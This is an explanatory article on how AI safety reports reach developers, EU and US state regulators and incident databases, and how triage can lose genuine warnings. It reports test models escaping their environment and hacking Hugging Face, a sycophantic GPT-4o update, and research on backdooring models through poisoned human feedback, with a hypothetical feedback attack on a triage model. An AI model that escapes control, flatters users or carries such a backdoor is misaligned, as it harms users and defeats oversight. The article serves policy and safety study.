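Someone who notices a dangerous fault in an AI system can report it to the company that made it, a government office or a public database. Each has to sort the reports it receives, so each can lose a genuine warning in the same ways that bug trackers and complaint forms do. Most government channels are new, and few of the organisations have published how they sort reports or how many they close.

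| Channel | Status, December 2026 | Who may report | Who reads first | AI sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and feedback in AI products | Open | Any user | Often nobody, as software adds up the ratings | Mostly not public |
| Developers' bug bounties | Open | Outside researchers | On HackerOne, an AI agent or an analyst | Disclosed by HackerOne |
| Developers' staff concern lines | Mandatory for large developers under California law | Staff who work on serious risks | The company | Not public |
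| EU serious-incident reports | Main rules for high-risk systems postponed | Companies that provide the systems | National authorities | Not public |
| EU complaint tool | Open | Anyone, under their own name | The EU's AI Office | Not public |
| EU whistleblower tool | Open since November 2025 | People with a professional link to a provider | The EU's AI Office | Not public |
| California incident portal | Open | Developers and the public | Office of Emergency Services | Not public |
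| New York incident reports | Law takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developers and the public | A new state AI office | Not public |
| AI Incident Database | Open | Anyone | Human editors | Software can suggest similar incidents |

### Channels that developers run

Users can report a chatbot's answer with a thumbs-down, but they rarely give a reason. The developer may only count these ratings or use them in training, and neither requires a person to read them. Users can usually also write a comment or flag a conversation, but developers publish little about what happens to these reports.

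More is known about bug bounties, partly because HackerOne describes its AI triage and cases like Tenable's are public. In that case, a bot classed a real flaw in an Anthropic tool as "informative". But bounties suit software flaws better than harmful model behaviour. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it excluded harmful or false answers and asked people to report those through a separate form, without a reward. Anthropic has since offered rewards for ways around its models' safeguards, but this still excludes most of the problems an ordinary user would notice.

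Employees are often the first to see problems. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks, according to the National Law Review. The company must also update the reporter every month and show each report to its officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in it, which makes it harder for one manager to close a report quietly.

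The law protects fewer people than its supporters wanted. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A customer support worker probably doesn't qualify, even though they may be the first to see a pattern in complaints. California's general whistleblower law may still apply if the company has broken the law.

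### The European Union's routes

Under the EU's AI Act, the reporting channel depends on who is reporting and what kind of AI is involved. Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning among this requirement's aims. The requirement may not produce many warnings for some time, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to give companies more time to comply with some duties (Paul, Weiss, *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*). The main rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

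Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission.

Members of the public can use the AI Act complaint tool only if they give their name and contact details. The tool covers AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that these are mainly products a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* page excludes complaints that providers of general-purpose models have broken the duties specific to those models. A valid complaint outside the tool's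 scope may therefore go unaddressed unless the AI Office refers it elsewhere, which it does only with the complainant's consent.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel for complaints. They have to sign the complaint, and the model's provider can get access to the file when it defends itself, so a small company that depends on the provider might decide not to complain. The Commission keeps these files for 10 years after closing them, which would at least let an auditor reread old complaints after a later incident.

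Only the whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports. People with a professional connection to an AI provider can use it, and its secure inbox lets them follow their report and answer questions without giving their name (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they receive confirmation of receipt within seven working days, a decision within 14 on whether the AI Office is responsible, and feedback within three to six months. As the whistleblower group AIWI warned, people who used the tool had no specific protection from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act until August 2026, about eight months after it launched.

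The Commission's public pages on these tools don't disclose whether AI sorts the reports. PPC Land found that the privacy statement for the channel used by companies rules out using personal data for automated decisions. Software could probably still rank the complaints for a person to read. In the Instagram case, a low ranking alone kept a report from being read.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the general-purpose models trained with the most computing power) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The National Law Review's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised access to a model's weights or a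 loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

The public can report such incidents too, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the law, the office must review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public, so staff could legally leave every public report unread. It isn't public whether they read them all or use software to choose which ones to read. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

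In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No disclosure rule applied, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), and the public learned of the incident because OpenAI chose to announce it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

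Nobody had to file a report here, so no triage system made a mistake, but the effect on oversight can be much the same as if one had wrongly dismissed a report. A threshold that requires injury or death for many kinds of incident excludes reports of near misses that might have helped prevent such harm. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, also proposed wider incident reporting, citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A lower threshold would bring in more of these warnings but also many more reports that need no action, so California would have to sort reports more carefully than it does now.

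New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state must also let the public report incidents, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Large developers can already register, and the state attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office that will oversee the reports got its first full-time employee in September 2026, Spangler reports in Newsday. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

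A public channel can lose most of the reports it receives, as happened under an older New York City rule on AI hiring tools. People can complain about these tools by calling 311, the city's general information line. A state audit in December 2025 found that 75% of calls about the tools went to the wrong place, according to Braidwood (2026), who runs an AI company. Those complaints never reached the people who could have judged them, even though no attacker was involved and apparently no AI.

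### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, mostly news articles that members of the public submit. Human editors decide what to include. The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses software to find and classify news reports.

Anyone can check the entries in public AI incident databases, and developers can't close them. But the databases depend heavily on published sources, so a fault that only a few people have noticed won't usually appear until a journalist writes about it. Listing a fault also doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. The databases are most useful for recognising that a new report resembles an old incident at another company.

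### Three reports among 6,000

Suppose a developer updates its chatbot, and the new version sometimes tells people who have missed a dose of a blood thinner to take a double dose the next day. That week, the developer receives 6,000 complaints, of which 600 are genuine. Three concern the blood thinner. One person writes that the chatbot gave "bad advice about Dad's tablets". Another quotes the answer and asks if it is right. The third writes in Portuguese and complains mainly about the chatbot's tone.

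A filter trained on past complaints has learned from thousands in which people disagreed with a chatbot's answer, and staff usually took no action on them. Its training data contains no examples of this fault, because the fault began with the update. Each of the three reports resembles the many complaints that staff closed.

After one pass through its training examples, Canale's small triage model closed 11% of familiar attack alerts but 36% of unfamiliar ones. If the company's filter had the same error rates and judged each report independently, it would close all three reports about 0.1% of the time for a familiar fault and 5% for a new one. The real risk is probably higher, because the three reports have the same weaknesses. If the filter always treated them alike, it would close all three reports of a new fault 36% of the time.

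The company wouldn't see the loss of these three reports in its statistics. If the filter already closed 66 of the 600 genuine reports, losing three more would raise the loss rate from 11% to 11.5%. But if only one affected user in 100 complained, the three reports represent about 300 people who received the dangerous advice, and more will receive it every day until someone reads a complaint.

Filters work best on common problems that the company already knows about. The first warnings of a new danger are likely to be few and badly described, since nobody yet knows what to look for.

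A better system would rate how much harm a report describes as well as how likely it is to be valid. If 150 of the 6,000 complaints mention medicine, a person could read those 150 in five hours, at two minutes each. The company could also look for sudden changes in the number of complaints about a particular problem. Three complaints about missed doses in the week after an update, following months with none, deserve more attention than 300 about slow replies if there are usually 290.

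Both methods have gaps. A list of dangerous subjects covers only the dangers someone has thought of, and three complaints about the same problem may not be grouped together if they are worded differently. For a product of this size, the company could have people skim every complaint. At 30 seconds each, 6,000 complaints would take 50 hours, little more than one person's working week. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can't rely on this, so it needs a filter, which will be least reliable for the most important reports.

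### OpenAI's overly flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. The update flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company launched the update because of good ratings, despite warnings beforehand.

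During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score an answer for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training on ratings can also teach a model to agree too readily, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

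Ratings then helped the update pass its tests. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The results were good, as were those of most of the automated evaluations. However, some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before launch. The company launched the update because it gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

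The update reached all users on April 25. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day.

Nobody suppressed the testers' doubts, and the decision-makers had heard them. But they had vague objections from a few people and favourable averages from many, and an average is a poor way to detect rare harm. Suppose 10,000 people try an update and 5,600 prefer it. If it gives seriously harmful encouragement to 20 of the others, they make up only 0.2% of the total, so the update still looks popular. The problem is worse if those 20 people like what they hear, because each harmful answer then counts as a success.

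OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model earlier. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would revise how it uses feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

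These changes are sensible, but OpenAI still decides which doubts are serious. The account doesn't say how many testers objected or how strongly users preferred the update, so outsiders can't judge how hard the decision was. Still, the account is unusually candid, and most companies have published nothing comparable about a warning they overruled.

### False feedback in training

The users who liked the flattering model were honest. Researchers have also tested what happens when people give false feedback on purpose.

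In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator, someone a developer pays to compare a model's answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers during its own training. Rando and Tramèr falsified some comparisons to favour harmful answers whenever a secret word was present. Falsifying 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers with that word from 75% to 44%. Corrupting the finished chatbot required falsifying about 5% of the data, which would be easier for a dishonest contractor than for one annotator on a large project.

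Tampering with a model may require only an ordinary user's access. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a single user could plant false facts or insecure programming habits in a model by rating its answers, if the developer later trained the model on those ratings. The false information then reached other users. This was an experiment, and a developer that filters its ratings or limits each account's influence would be harder to attack.

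Neither study involved report triage, but a triage model that learns from feedback could have the same weakness. If companies can rate how well the model handled complaints about them, a company could approve every closure and object whenever the model forwards a complaint, and the next version might close more of them. This would change how the model judges later complaints from people the attacker has never heard of, whereas the false reviewer notes that Lu and colleagues tested affected one verdict at a time. No such attack is publicly known. The operator can make such an attack much harder by training only on closures that an independent person has checked, and by submitting the same set of seeded reports before and after each update.

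### How NASA reads reports from pilots

Aviation has a much older system for collecting early warnings. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too soon and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a reliable way to warn pilots at other airlines.

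The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with money from the FAA. NASA does not regulate the pilots, controllers and mechanics who send in reports, or employ them to fly or repair airliners.

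When a report arrives, NASA records the date, and at least two analysts with aviation experience read it. They look first for hazards that need immediate action and can send an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix the problem. They then match reports about the same event and choose some for closer study, which may include calling the reporter. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it to the reporter, and it removes identifying details before adding a report to its public database. NASA passes information about accidents and crimes to the authorities without this protection.

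A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can use the stamped slip to avoid a fine or suspension, if the case meets certain other conditions. This gives people a reason to report their own mistakes, and they have proof that they did if NASA loses the report.

ASRS also does triage, and most reports never get a detailed study, but people read every report before deciding how much attention it deserves. In recent years, it has received more than 100,000 reports a year, or about 2,000 a week, roughly as many as the Claude Code tracker received in early 2026. Human reading therefore appears feasible at this scale, although it requires a permanent staff of experts.

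Some advantages of aviation incident reporting would be difficult to copy for AI. Pilots and controllers have similar training and can describe an event in terms the analysts understand, whereas a chatbot user may not know that an answer was dangerous. Most users also have no licence to protect, so immunity would mean little to them, though it could matter a great deal to engineers at an AI company. An AI developer can also change its model overnight, so an analyst who calls the reporter a week later may be unable to reproduce the problem.

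### A proposal for reports from outside researchers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for people outside AI companies to report flaws in general-purpose AI. It borrows from software security, where researchers have long had accepted ways to disclose vulnerabilities, but covers a wider range of problems, including harmful or discriminatory behaviour.

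Under the proposal, researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules for testing systems responsibly. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A shared coordination centre would send each report to everyone it might affect.

A weakness of private bounties is that only one company receives each report. Suppose a researcher finds wording that makes models from five companies reveal personal data from their training. If the company that receives the report closes it at triage, the other four never hear of the problem. A coordination centre could send the report to all five. One of them might recognise the danger even if the others dismissed it, and companies that build products on these models could take precautions.

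A legal promise not to sue or ban researchers matters because those who fear either may never submit a report. A standard form would also help triage by recording details that people often leave out, such as the exact model version. But requiring the form will exclude people who know only that a chatbot gave a relative bad advice. It would be better to let anyone submit a rough description and have staff fill in the rest.

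Developers have reasonable objections too. A centre that holds details of unfixed flaws in many models would be an attractive target for thieves. Researchers and developers may also disagree about what counts as a flaw, since an answer that one person considers biased may follow the company's written policy. The paper sets out a design, so it can't show how many more flaws the system would catch or what it would cost to run.

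### Independence, receipts and their costs

An independent reader matters most when a report embarrasses the developer, because employees who expect the company to dismiss it may stay silent. But whoever funds the reader can cut its budget. The reader also needs someone with authority who will act on its alerts. NASA, for example, collects voluntary aviation safety reports but can't order an airline to repair a plane. A regulator has that authority, but engineers may hesitate to tell it about their own mistakes. It seems best to have both, with a neutral body reading voluntary reports and a regulator receiving mandatory ones.

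Sending a report to more than one place protects it from a single bad decision. This helped in the LiteLLM case, where people had warned PyPI directly while the attacker was burying the public warning. A second channel helps much less if the office receiving the report forwards everything to the developer or sorts reports with the same model as the first office. It also gives more people access to sensitive details. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. States would not have to build their own systems, but a breach of the platform could expose every state's reports.

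Receipts are easy to provide. The EU's complaint tool gives each complainant a reference number, and its whistleblower tool lets even anonymous reporters receive replies. An attacker can't learn how the filter works from a receipt that only confirms arrival, but such a receipt can falsely reassure the reporter. It should therefore also state when a decision is due and how to object if none comes.

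A portal open to the public can be flooded with reports, and if it is anonymous, staff can't use reporter scores to screen them. Keeping developers' mandatory reports in a separate queue would at least stop a flood from delaying those. But the office might then neglect the public queue, which may contain the only reports that contradict a developer's account. If staff can't read every public report during a flood, they can read a random share and keep the rest for later.

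Confidentiality is the hardest of these to balance. New York's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and California's are too. The exemptions make sense, since a report may name a frightened employee or describe a weakness that criminals could use. But they also prevent journalists and researchers from checking closed reports for any that staff should have acted on.

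The states could publish how many reports came from the public, how many a person read, and how many were closed by software, without publishing the reports themselves. Starting in 2027, California must produce an annual summary of incidents that leaves out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The summary only has to cover incidents the office has reviewed, so it can leave out a warning from the public that nobody read.
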